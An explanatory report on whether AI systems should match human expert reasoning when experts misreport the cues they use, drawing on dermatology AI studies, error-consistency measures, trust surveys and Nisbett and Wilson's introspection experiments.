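# Should AI reasoning match human reasoning when experts misreport their own cues?

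## What it means for an AI to reason as an expert does

Cognitive alignment means that an AI system reasons similarly to its users. Researchers who call for it want the system to give correct answers, reach them in a way a competent person would recognise, and explain them faithfully, by naming the factors that actually produced them. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when stakes are high, this may be the only kind of AI some people will trust to act for them, and they support this with a survey of what users want.

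Requiring an AI to reason as an expert does assumes that someone knows how the expert reasons. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, but her account of her judgments may not fit the judgments she makes. A system can then match her account without matching her judgments.

### Stated, used and valid cues

A cue is a piece of information in a case that a judge, human or machine, can use to reach a judgment. For a doctor looking at a mole, the raggedness of its border and the patient's age are cues. Stated cues are those the judge says it used. Used cues are those that change the judge's answer when they vary. Valid cues are those that correlate with the correct answer in the setting where the judgment is made.

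Psychologists have older names for two of these. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, define "ecological validity" as how accurately a cue represents the thing being judged, and "cue utilization" as how much weight a person gives the cue. Both terms come from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. A study of nurses' risk assessments, *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (2016), treats both as correlations, which is looser than the definition of a used cue above. For example, if older patients tend to have more ragged moles, ragged borders will correlate with the judgments of a doctor who looks only at age.

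Suppose a dermatologist uses three cues to decide which moles to biopsy. The weights she says she gives the cues differ from the weights that best fit her decisions, and both differ from the weights that best predict which moles are cancerous.

| | Border | Colour | Patient's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights she states | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weights her decisions reveal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Valid weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

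Suppose a model uses the valid weights, and we measure distance by adding up the three differences. The model's distance from the specialist's stated weights is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.80, and its distance from her used weights is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10. Her used weights are also 0.80 from her stated weights. Whether the model "matches" her therefore depends on which of her two sets of weights we compare it with.

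The gap between the weights an expert states and the weights she uses can change the decision in a single case. Suppose a man of eighty has a smooth mole that is fairly even in colour, and each cue is scored for suspicion from 0 to 1: border 0.2, colour 0.3 and age 0.9. Her stated weights give a total of 0.31. The weights she uses give 0.58, and the valid weights give about the same. If she biopsies any mole that scores above 0.50, she and the model would both biopsy this one, but a student following the rule she would teach would not.

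The example is invented but plausible. A group at New York University devised the ABCD rule in 1985, and *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* (2020) describes it as a simple framework for teaching the early features of melanoma: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation, and diameter above 6 mm. The list omits age, yet *Clinical Clues to Avoid Missing Melanoma When Morphology is Not Enough* (2021) calls age "the strongest single clinical information" influencing the clinician's decision. That is the authors' estimate rather than a measurement, and they are not misreporting their cues, since they name age openly. The invented specialist is more like a doctor who recites the ABCD list but decides by something else.

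A mismatch between stated and used weights may arise because the researcher measured the wrong thing, not because the judge lacks self-knowledge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, separates limited self-insight from "measurement mismatch", where the researcher's measure of an attribute differs from what the person perceives. If software computes border irregularity in a way that misses what a specialist sees as ragged, her decisions will seem not to depend on the border even though they do. A gap due to measurement mismatch should shrink as the measures get closer to what people perceive, while a gap due to poor self-insight should remain.

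When people state how much weight they give a cue, they may also be describing how they intend to decide rather than how they do decide. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices favour degrees from elite universities. They hold that a system acting for her should reflect the reasoning she endorses, not just the pattern in her choices. That is a reasonable goal, but it means giving up the claim that the system reasons as she does. Statements may also convey what people want less effectively than choices do. In the online experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects on average communicated their preferences to an AI more effectively through their choices than through written instructions. Diagnoses, unlike preferences, can be checked against an independent result. A biopsy can show that the specialist was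 wrong, so the cues she uses can be compared with those that actually predict the disease.

### Levels at which two judges can match

Two judges can match in their answers, their errors, the cues they use, the weights they give those cues, the order of their steps, and their internal representations, which are the patterns of activity in a brain or network that stand for the things being judged. A match at one level does not imply a match at another.

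Computer science has a clean case of identical answers from different procedures. Quicksort and Mergesort put any list in the same order by different steps. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the pair to argue that similar output is necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. They look at errors instead, since two accurate judges will agree on most cases whatever they are doing. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

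κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂. Suppose two judges each classify 90 of 100 moles correctly. We would expect them to agree on 82 by chance. If they share one of their ten errors, they agree on 82 and κ is 0. If they share eight, they agree on 96 and κ is about 0.78, although each judge's accuracy is still 90%.

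Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen image-recognition networks with people who named everyday objects in altered pictures. The networks' errors were more alike than the people's were. Consistency between the networks' errors and the people's was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

Error consistency treats all joint errors alike. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two equally accurate systems, one of which classifies bears as cats and the other as books. The paper adds a measure, misclassification agreement, which counts how often two judges who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to newer models and distorted images. Vision-language models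 were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people as much as people agree with each other. Together, the papers show that similar accuracy doesn't imply similar errors. But naming chairs and dogs takes no specialist knowledge, so the results don't show how far a diagnostic model's errors differ from a dermatologist's.

Judgments based on different cues can agree because cues can substitute for one another. Scholten and colleagues give the example of a tourist guessing the height of a skyscraper, who can count floors or compare it with the buildings nearby. Weights can also differ with little loss of accuracy. The same paper recounts the argument that giving every cue equal weight often predicts about as well as careful weighting.

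The order of steps is even harder to infer from answers. If each of the specialist's cues simply points towards cancer or away from it, there are eight possible combinations. A judge who checks only the patient's age will agree with the valid-weights model in six of them. In the other two, border and colour both point against age, and the model's sum is exactly balanced. The specialist's used weights give the same six answers and the same two ties, since 0.20 and 0.30 also add up to 0.50. These are three different procedures, one of which ignores the mole entirely, but their answers could differ only in the two tied cases. Something like this happens in practice. Keswani and colleagues note that researchers often model people as adding up weighted factors, while many people, when interviewed, turned out to use rules with thresholds.

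Two systems can produce the same output without sharing the same internal representation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a small network that an open-ended evolutionary search had produced, whose entire output was a picture of a skull, and trained another network by the standard method to produce the same picture. The outputs matched, but the hidden units, each of which can be drawn as an image, did not. In the conventionally trained network, the information behind a single concept was scattered in disconnected pieces. One network per picture is a toy setting, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is enough to provide a counterexample. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of such comparisons, also reports that closer internal similarity to people does not always bring more human-like behaviour.

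A match at one level is still some evidence of a match at another. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that their error measures correlate strongly with measures of internal similarity.

Keswani and colleagues ask which level of reasoning people mean when they want an AI that "thinks like I think". They lean towards the conscious, feature-level reasoning that users employ in specific decisions, which this report describes as cues and weights. That is sensible, because nobody needs a diagnostic program to share their neural activity. But conscious reasoning is the reasoning a person can state, so choosing this level implicitly favours the cues people say they use over the cues they actually use.

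### Three things "divergence" can mean

When a model relies on cues that experts do not name, or do not use, people tend to call it divergence. The term covers three situations that need different responses.

The model may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the setting where the model will be used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. Shape and location both fit the labels in the training data, so the data could not show that shape was the intended cue.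 Testing the network on more data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

Alternatively, the model may rely on a valid cue that people do not use. The best-known candidates come from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced these examples, which most researchers had taken for malfunctions, to patterns in ordinary image data that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to humans. Networks trained only on adversarial images, labelled with the answers that the alterations were designed to produce, classified normal photographs well. The explanation does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates samples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial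 bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained model.

Does a predictive pattern that no human can see count as knowledge? In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that such a pattern need not be either signal or noise. It can also be an artifact, which the method of observation introduces but which can still be useful for prediction. For example, you can tell from a lens flare in a photograph where the light source is, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner contrasts this with birds that have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Both kinds of cue are equally strange to people, so we can't tell from a cue's strangeness which kind a model has found.

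Finally, the model may use a valid cue that people forbid. Keswani and colleagues observe that many users would reject reasoning that depends on gender or ethnicity in ways that reinforce structural inequities, even if it improved accuracy. They also cite military medics who will hand decisions to a colleague whose risk tolerance differs from theirs within a professional range, but often not to one who favours patients from his own group. Accuracy tests cannot detect that a cue is forbidden, because by assumption the cue improves predictions. Removing it may make the model less accurate, and the people who forbid it accept that.

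Real systems mix these situations. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) analysed a competition in which teams built models to pick out skin cancers, scored on 370,704 lesions from 935 patients. Across the top 500 models, risk scores rose with redder hue (a correlation of −0.55 on the hue scale) but correlated only weakly with border irregularity (0.18) and asymmetry (0.07), two of the four items in the ABCD rule that doctors learn. That rule is for melanoma, and only 99 of the 342 cancers were melanomas, so the models may depart less from medical teaching than these correlations suggest. The correlation with hue also does not prove that the models used hue as a cue.

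The team's removal experiments on the winning model come closer to showing which cues it uses, but they have a different weakness. Adding the patient's age and sex, the lesion's place on the body and the hospital's name to a version without photographs raised the score from 0.949 to 0.957. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random cancer above a random harmless lesion.) Age is probably a valid cue everywhere. The hospital's name may only reflect how many cancers each hospital contributed, which would make it a shortcut that doesn't carry over to other hospitals. Because the four cues were added together, the 0.008 gain doesn't show how much each contributed or how much would remain at a new clinic.

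### Trustworthiness and misalignment

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy relative to a "contract", a stated thing it should do, if it is capable of maintaining that contract. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by making the model worse and seeing whether trust drops. A doctor who trusts a program for its polished interface will still trust it after it gets worse, so her trust is unwarranted.

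Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands the model's true reasoning and finds that it fits her prior beliefs about good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Trust is extrinsic when it rests on tested behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Cognitive alignment belongs to the intrinsic route, which is a problem for the skin specialist. Her beliefs about good reasoning are presumably her stated weights, so she will prefer a model that uses those weights to one that uses the valid weights, even though the second is better at finding cancers, which is the contract she cares about. Jacovi and colleagues do count a prior belief as relevant only if it helps uphold the contract, but that condition is hard to meet for a specialist whose self-description is off by 0.80.

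A contract can also concern means. "Do not use the patient's ethnicity" is one, and a model can break it while its diagnoses improve.

Misalignment here means that the system pursues or tracks something other than what its users want. Some papers use the word more broadly. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) adopts the term "process misalignment" for models that predict people's decisions without following their process, and quotes a participant in a study of kidney allocation who objected that such systems "don't think like a human". *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) counts correct behaviour for the wrong internal reasons as a form of misalignment. The robot case is a real worry when the wrong reasons will later produce wrong behaviour, or when the user has forbidden them. Otherwise, calling the reasons "wrong" may mean only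 that they differ from one's own.

An unfamiliar cue is therefore at most evidence of misalignment. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often unfamiliar cues appear in systems that track the wrong thing than in systems that track the right one. Where experts' own accounts are unreliable, good systems will often surprise them. The model with the valid weights, for example, tracks exactly what the specialist wants, even though it looks unfamiliar to her. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues also allow that people may want a system to improve on human performance in medical or safety-critical applications, in which case they don't intend it to copy the human rule.

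Using the same cues as experts doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to recognise the disease either. In the skin-cancer competition, 369,788 of the 370,704 lesions had never been biopsied, and all of these were labelled benign or indeterminate. Any cancer that the clinicians overlooked would be among them. A model could therefore weigh border, colour and age as a dermatologist would, and score well, but have learned to identify only the cancers that doctors already find.

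## The case for AI that reasons as people do: arguments and surveys

Keswani and colleagues open with three people who each have to choose an AI: a literary editor, a fiduciary who manages a family's money, and a doctor who must decide which dying patient gets a kidney. Each can have a system that reasons as they would, or one that makes similar decisions in some other way. Keswani and colleagues think many people would pick the first if the two were about equally accurate, especially when the stakes are high. They want machine-learning researchers to be able to build such a system for people who will trust no other kind, though they don't claim it is always best.

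### The argument

The case starts with the claim that people would find AI easier to understand if it reasoned as they do. Keswani and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own. Following an unfamiliar line of thought takes effort because people have to set their own aside. Some clinicians also expect AI that uses human-like strategies to be easier to interpret, and in one study specialists struggled with explanations that didn't reflect how people in their discipline reason. This evidence is suggestive, but Keswani and colleagues say nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. They also report that researchers have checked under 1% of methods for explaining AI to see whether people understand the explanations.

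Familiar reasoning should also be easier to predict and correct. People who work in medicine and the military say they need to know an AI's rationale to tell where it might fail. If a program weighs the same cues as its user, she can guess what it will do with a new case and say which weight to change. However, she would find it hard to notice errors that she would make herself. If a program used the weights that the skin specialist in the earlier example actually uses, it would miss the cancers she misses, and she would see nothing wrong. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a different approach can catch errors that people miss, but note mixed evidence on whether this improves joint performance.

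Finally, someone who delegates ethical decisions to an AI may want it to act for what she regards as the right reasons. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that users forgive an AI's errors more readily when they think it follows sound and well-intentioned principles. This argument doesn't depend on human-like reasoning improving understanding or accuracy. It is most persuasive when no independent result can show which decision was right.

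### What the survey found

Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think like them, so they ran one. They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately say how it reached its output.
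- Machine-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own.
- Human-Reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its design mirrors "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

Survey participants were told to assume that all three were equally accurate. When asked whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, 86.6% said yes. The question was easy to say yes to, since a single scenario was enough.

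Participants then chose between the three kinds, or stated no preference, for 16 specific uses. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, deciding on bail and choosing military targets. People leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather. The preference for human-like reasoning was clearest for decisions about what someone deserves or ought to do, and weaker where the AI's answer could later be checked against what happened.

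The descriptions make it hard to tell what people were choosing, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. Many participants also gave reasons that had little to do with whether the AI reasons like a person. One wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion." Machine-Reasoning AI, as described, would have told them its process. Others did care about familiarity. One, who presents results to corporate stakeholders, had learned that they distrust unfamiliar reasoning.

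A ranking exercise separated the two wishes better. Participants ranked six systems for life-and-death decisions by autonomous vehicles and for allocating kidneys. Their top three were all easy to understand. They ranked a human-like system they could modify first, a human-like system they could not modify second, and a machine-like system they could modify third. They therefore put likeness to humans ahead of being able to modify the system, even among systems they could easily understand. This is the survey's best evidence that people want likeness for its own sake.

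In that exercise, though, "accuracy" meant how well the AI's decisions matched those the participant would make with enough time and information, so no AI could be more accurate than the participant's own considered judgment.

The ratings also suggest that people want conflicting things from AI. Participants rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, for high-stakes and low-stakes uses. The rating for deciding as the user would was only 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high, the smallest increase of the five. The rating for a clear explanation rose by 0.80, and the rating for correcting systematic errors or biases rose by 0.76. When the survey asked about autonomous vehicles and kidneys, over half of participants called such corrections essential or very desirable. This conflicts with wanting an AI that reasons as its user does, because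 an AI that corrects the user's systematic errors reasons differently from the user, or at least from how the user reasons now.

Holding accuracy equal is a reasonable way to isolate a preference, but it removes the trade-off that makes the choice hard. The survey doesn't show how many missed cancers a patient would accept in return for familiar reasoning. Outside a survey, people rarely know that two systems are equally accurate, and they may treat familiar reasoning as a sign of accuracy. Participants also didn't use a working system, so their answers may not predict what they would do with one.

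It also matters that the participants were members of the public, because someone who has never allocated a kidney has no settled method for an AI to match. A transplant surgeon does, and might be more attached to it or more aware of its failures. Keswani and colleagues call the study a pilot and ask for further work with people who have different kinds of expertise.

### What raises trust and what earns it

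*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) concerns medical triage, where experts disagree and there is often no single right answer. According to Keswani and colleagues' summary of the paper, both crowdsourced participants and military triage experts were more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate to it, if they thought it made medical decisions the way they would.

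DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds triage algorithms on this idea in a programme called In the Moment. Turek, in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Researchers can measure that willingness, but a medic may be as willing to delegate to a bad algorithm as to a good one. The programme therefore also aims for a numerical alignment score that could help establish "appropriate" trust. McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe its goal as "AI beyond competence", which suggests that the algorithm should match the expert in addition to being competent.

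In triage, an AI that decides as the medic does could deserve more of her trust as well as gain it. If she wants the AI to apply her priorities, and no fact settles whose priorities are correct, then an AI that shares them does what she asked. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, it keeps the contract. But this requires the AI to actually share her priorities, whereas the finding concerns AIs that people *perceived* as deciding like them.

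Diagnosis is different because a biopsy can show whether it is correct. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a program to reason in dermatologists' terms. Fourteen dermatologists marked features such as grey patterns or thick branched lines on 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The program learned to detect these features and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that suggest melanoma. Then 116 clinicians diagnosed images, first alone, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well.

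| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the clinicians got right. The program's diagnosis improved accuracy, but the further gain from the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, when clinicians saw explanations, their trust in the program rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

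So trust rose without a clear improvement in performance. In the last phase the program displayed its confidence as a useful warning, but clinicians trusted its low-confidence diagnoses (6.96 out of 10) as much as its high-confidence ones (6.95). They also agreed with its wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time, up from 63% without explanations. That increase could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the worry that explanations make people less critical.

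In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians trusted the program more when its reasons overlapped with theirs, which is often taken as support for human-like reasoning. The correlation was only 0.087 overall, 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the last figure was negative because the program often gave "melanoma simulator" as its explanation for harmless moles, which many clinicians did not accept. The study's main comparison was between the program with explanations and the same program without them. No clinician saw a machine-like explanation, so the 17.5% increase in trust can't be attributed to the explanations' similarity to human reasoning.

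The fourteen dermatologists knew each diagnosis before they chose the features that explained it, so the program learned the cues experts state when justifying a known answer. These may differ from the cues they use when they don't know the answer. The experts' explanations also had little in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two clinicians' explanations of the same image was 0.28, about the same as the overlap between clinicians and the program (0.27).

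Accuracy did rise in a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the program's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation, a statistically significant difference. Explanations may have helped this time because the new program was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation. But everyone saw the images with explanations second, so a second look may also have helped.

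The team also used eye tracking to count the dermatologists' fixations, or brief pauses on one spot. When the program gave explanations, dermatologists averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed with it and 16.7 when they agreed. Harder cases may cause both the disagreement and the extra fixations. But if disagreement prompts doctors to look again, an AI that makes the same mistakes they do won't prompt them to recheck those cases.

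The new program was more accurate partly because it also learned from images without marked features. It has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the features the program shows. A dermatologist could find the explanation familiar even if something else drove the diagnosis. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations that match a user's own criteria can steer her decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

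### Shared errors as evidence of shared reasoning

If people's accounts of their reasoning are unreliable, researchers can look at their mistakes instead. Xu and colleagues compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding.

Their measure of this, misclassification agreement (MA), corrects for chance:

MA = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

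Among the cases that both judges get wrong, p_o is the share in which they give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose a dermatologist and a program both misdiagnose 20 skin lesions and choose the same wrong disease for 14 of them. If we would expect them to agree on 8 by chance, then MA is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

This method needs at least three possible answers. If the only options are "melanoma" and "harmless", two judges who are both wrong about a mole must have given the same answer, and MA provides no information about how they reason. Chanda and colleagues' studies used only those two options, so MA could not have shown whether their programs make mistakes the way dermatologists do.

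Xu and colleagues tested the link between similar errors and similar internal representations only by comparing machines with each other, and they say further studies must establish whether it holds when people are involved. They also mention a weakness in the exam analogy, which is that students may choose the same wrong option because the question is ambiguous. Likewise, if a malignant mole looks harmless to everyone, judges will make the same error even when they use different cues.

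How human-like a model's errors are also depends on the difficulty of the cases. In the 2026 follow-up by Xu and colleagues, one family of image-recognition networks made more human-like errors on easier pictures, and another did on harder ones. On the most distorted pictures, where people did no better than chance, even people's errors had little in common with each other. Anyone who claims that a model "fails like a human" therefore has to specify the cases.

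Xu and colleagues go further and argue that models better aligned with humans are inherently more trustworthy. That doesn't follow from shared errors. An AI that makes a doctor's mistakes may well reason as she does, but it is a poor choice for a second opinion. The method is valuable because it reveals something about the reasoning people use without asking them to describe it.

### Matching stated, used or endorsed reasoning

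Keswani and colleagues accept that people misreport their reasoning because they make mistakes, mislead deliberately, or say what they think others want to hear. They still want to use self-reports, and cite a review to argue that these are more accurate than many alternatives. But the review's title, *Self-Reports Are Better Measurement Instruments Than Implicit Measures*, refers to a narrower comparison. Even if self-reports are better than implicit measures, they may still be less accurate than a record of someone's decisions.

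Their main remedy is to combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers could track which information people choose to reveal and where they look, ask them to think aloud, or fit models to their choices. They could also change the features a user says are important and see whether her answers change. The more the results of these methods agree, the more confident researchers can be about how she thinks.

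The last test can show that a stated cue has no effect, but it can't reveal a cue the expert never mentions. If a dermatologist relies on age but talks only about border and colour, researchers who vary only border and colour won't detect her reliance on age. They would also have to vary cues she didn't name.

Combining methods also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. The specialist in the earlier example states one set of weights, and her decisions imply another. More data would make both sets more precise, but they would still differ. Averaging them, which Keswani and colleagues do not propose, would produce weights that match neither her stated weights nor her decisions. It would also give the man of eighty with the smooth mole a score of 0.445, below the 0.50 needed for a biopsy, although both her actual judgment and the valid weights favour doing the biopsy.

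Keswani and colleagues would instead show the user the conflict, ask her why she thinks it exists, and let her say how to resolve it. The AI would then follow the reasoning she endorses. It is unclear whether this avoids the problem of misreporting.

The case largely holds for values. The hiring manager who says she values educational diversity is stating an aim, and she has an authority over her aims that she lacks over the causes of her past decisions. Her past choices don't make the statement false, and she may be glad to have an AI that holds her to it. There are still practical problems, since people may not know at first how they want to decide, and the model that best fits their choices can change over time.

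On factual questions, the reasoning an expert endorses is no more reliable than the reasoning she reports. Suppose the specialist learns how heavily she relies on age, decides that this is a bias, and tells the AI to use her stated weights. The man of eighty then goes home without a biopsy because her endorsement rested on a wrong belief about which cues predict cancer. She would do better to ask which weights find the most cancers, but then the weights would be judged by biopsy results rather than by her own reasoning.

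The survey's phrase "with sufficient time and information" also implies a standard of accuracy. A sensible specialist who had enough information about which moles turn out to be cancerous would adopt the valid weights, so an AI that matched that specialist would be accurate. For factual judgments, then, asking an AI to match what the user would endorse either preserves the user's mistakes or amounts to asking for accuracy.

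Matching the reasoning an expert would endorse, rather than the reasoning she uses now, also weakens the earlier arguments for AI that reasons as people do. Familiar reasoning is supposed to be easy to follow because it resembles how the user already thinks. Reasoning she would endorse only after studying thousands of biopsies might seem as foreign to her as a machine's. When the reasoning she uses, endorses and states conflict, one system can't match all three. An AI meant to stand in for her needs to match the reasoning she uses, while one meant to act on her ideals needs to match the reasoning she endorses. If she wants to check the AI against the rules she teaches, it should match the reasoning she states.

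### Should performance be enough?

One objection to cognitive alignment is that trust in AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance", as Korteling and colleagues (2021) put it in a passage Keswani and colleagues quote. Keswani and colleagues reply that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but that in some important contexts people still want AI to think like them. They also reject the claim that making AI think like people must make it less accurate. Their first reply relies on evidence about what people want, which doesn't establish what trust should be based on. That evidence may explain why a hospital's staff refuse to use an accurate program, but it doesn't show that they are right to refuse.

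In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that opaque decisions are more common in medicine than critics of AI realise. On this view, a doctor who relies on a well-tested program she can't explain is doing nothing unusual. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy.

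*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* offers a formal argument on the same side, treating delegation as a balance between how far an agent's values match one's own, how accurate it is, and which actions are available to it. Delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment of values, but delegating in a specific context can be the best choice even when the agent's values differ significantly, because its accuracy may make up for the difference. If accuracy can outweigh a difference in values, it should be able to outweigh a mere difference in cues. This supports the performance view more strongly for a program that only diagnoses moles than for a general-purpose assistant.

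We can judge a model by its performance alone only if we can measure that performance in the right setting. In triage, there may be no correct answer to measure against. In diagnosis, a model that relies on a shortcut can pass every test at one hospital and fail at the next. Critics of opaque AI have a point that knowing which cues a model uses can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in its test scores. But this is a reason to find out how a model reasons, not to make it reason like a person. In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to the first aim. People and AI systems would set out their assumptions, evidence and inferences, so that users can challenge a particular step and disagreement can be productive.

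Philosophers also dispute whether it is fair to ask AI for more transparency than we ask of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They think an AI should justify its decisions as people do, by citing something like beliefs and goals, without having to expose its inner workings. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that two kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they apply this argument to areas such as automated transport.

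Misreporting by experts strengthens the complaint that AI is unfairly held to a stricter standard. If a dermatologist can't reliably say which cues she used, it is odd to reject a program because it can't either. Yet there are practical reasons to ask more of the program. A hospital can test it on the same mole a thousand times, changing only the patient's age. A dermatologist can't be tested this way because she would tire and remember the mole. And if thousands of clinics use the same program, one bad cue will cause the same mistake in all of them.

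## What people can report about their own thinking: experiments on introspection and thinking aloud

The best-known evidence that people misreport their own cues comes from experiments on shoppers and students. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgments. Introspective access means knowledge of your own mental processes that someone observing your behaviour would lack. Critics have disputed how much the experiments prove, and other psychologists have worked out when people do report their thinking accurately. Accuracy depends partly on how practised a person is at the task, so the results for laypeople can't be applied to experts without adjustment.

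### Explaining a choice by what seems plausible

In their most famous experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

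In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the cue. But the cue influenced the other half, and hardly any of them mentioned it unprompted.

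Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit and sheerness of stockings are plausible reasons for liking them, but their position on a table isn't. If so, an observer from the same culture should be able to give the same explanation without having been there.

Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five things: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Female participants read the file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. A separate group of observers,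 who never saw the file, answered only general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. These shared mistakes are stronger evidence for the theory than the shared correct answers, because people who make the same mistakes have probably relied on the same assumptions, while people can reach the same correct answer in different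 ways.

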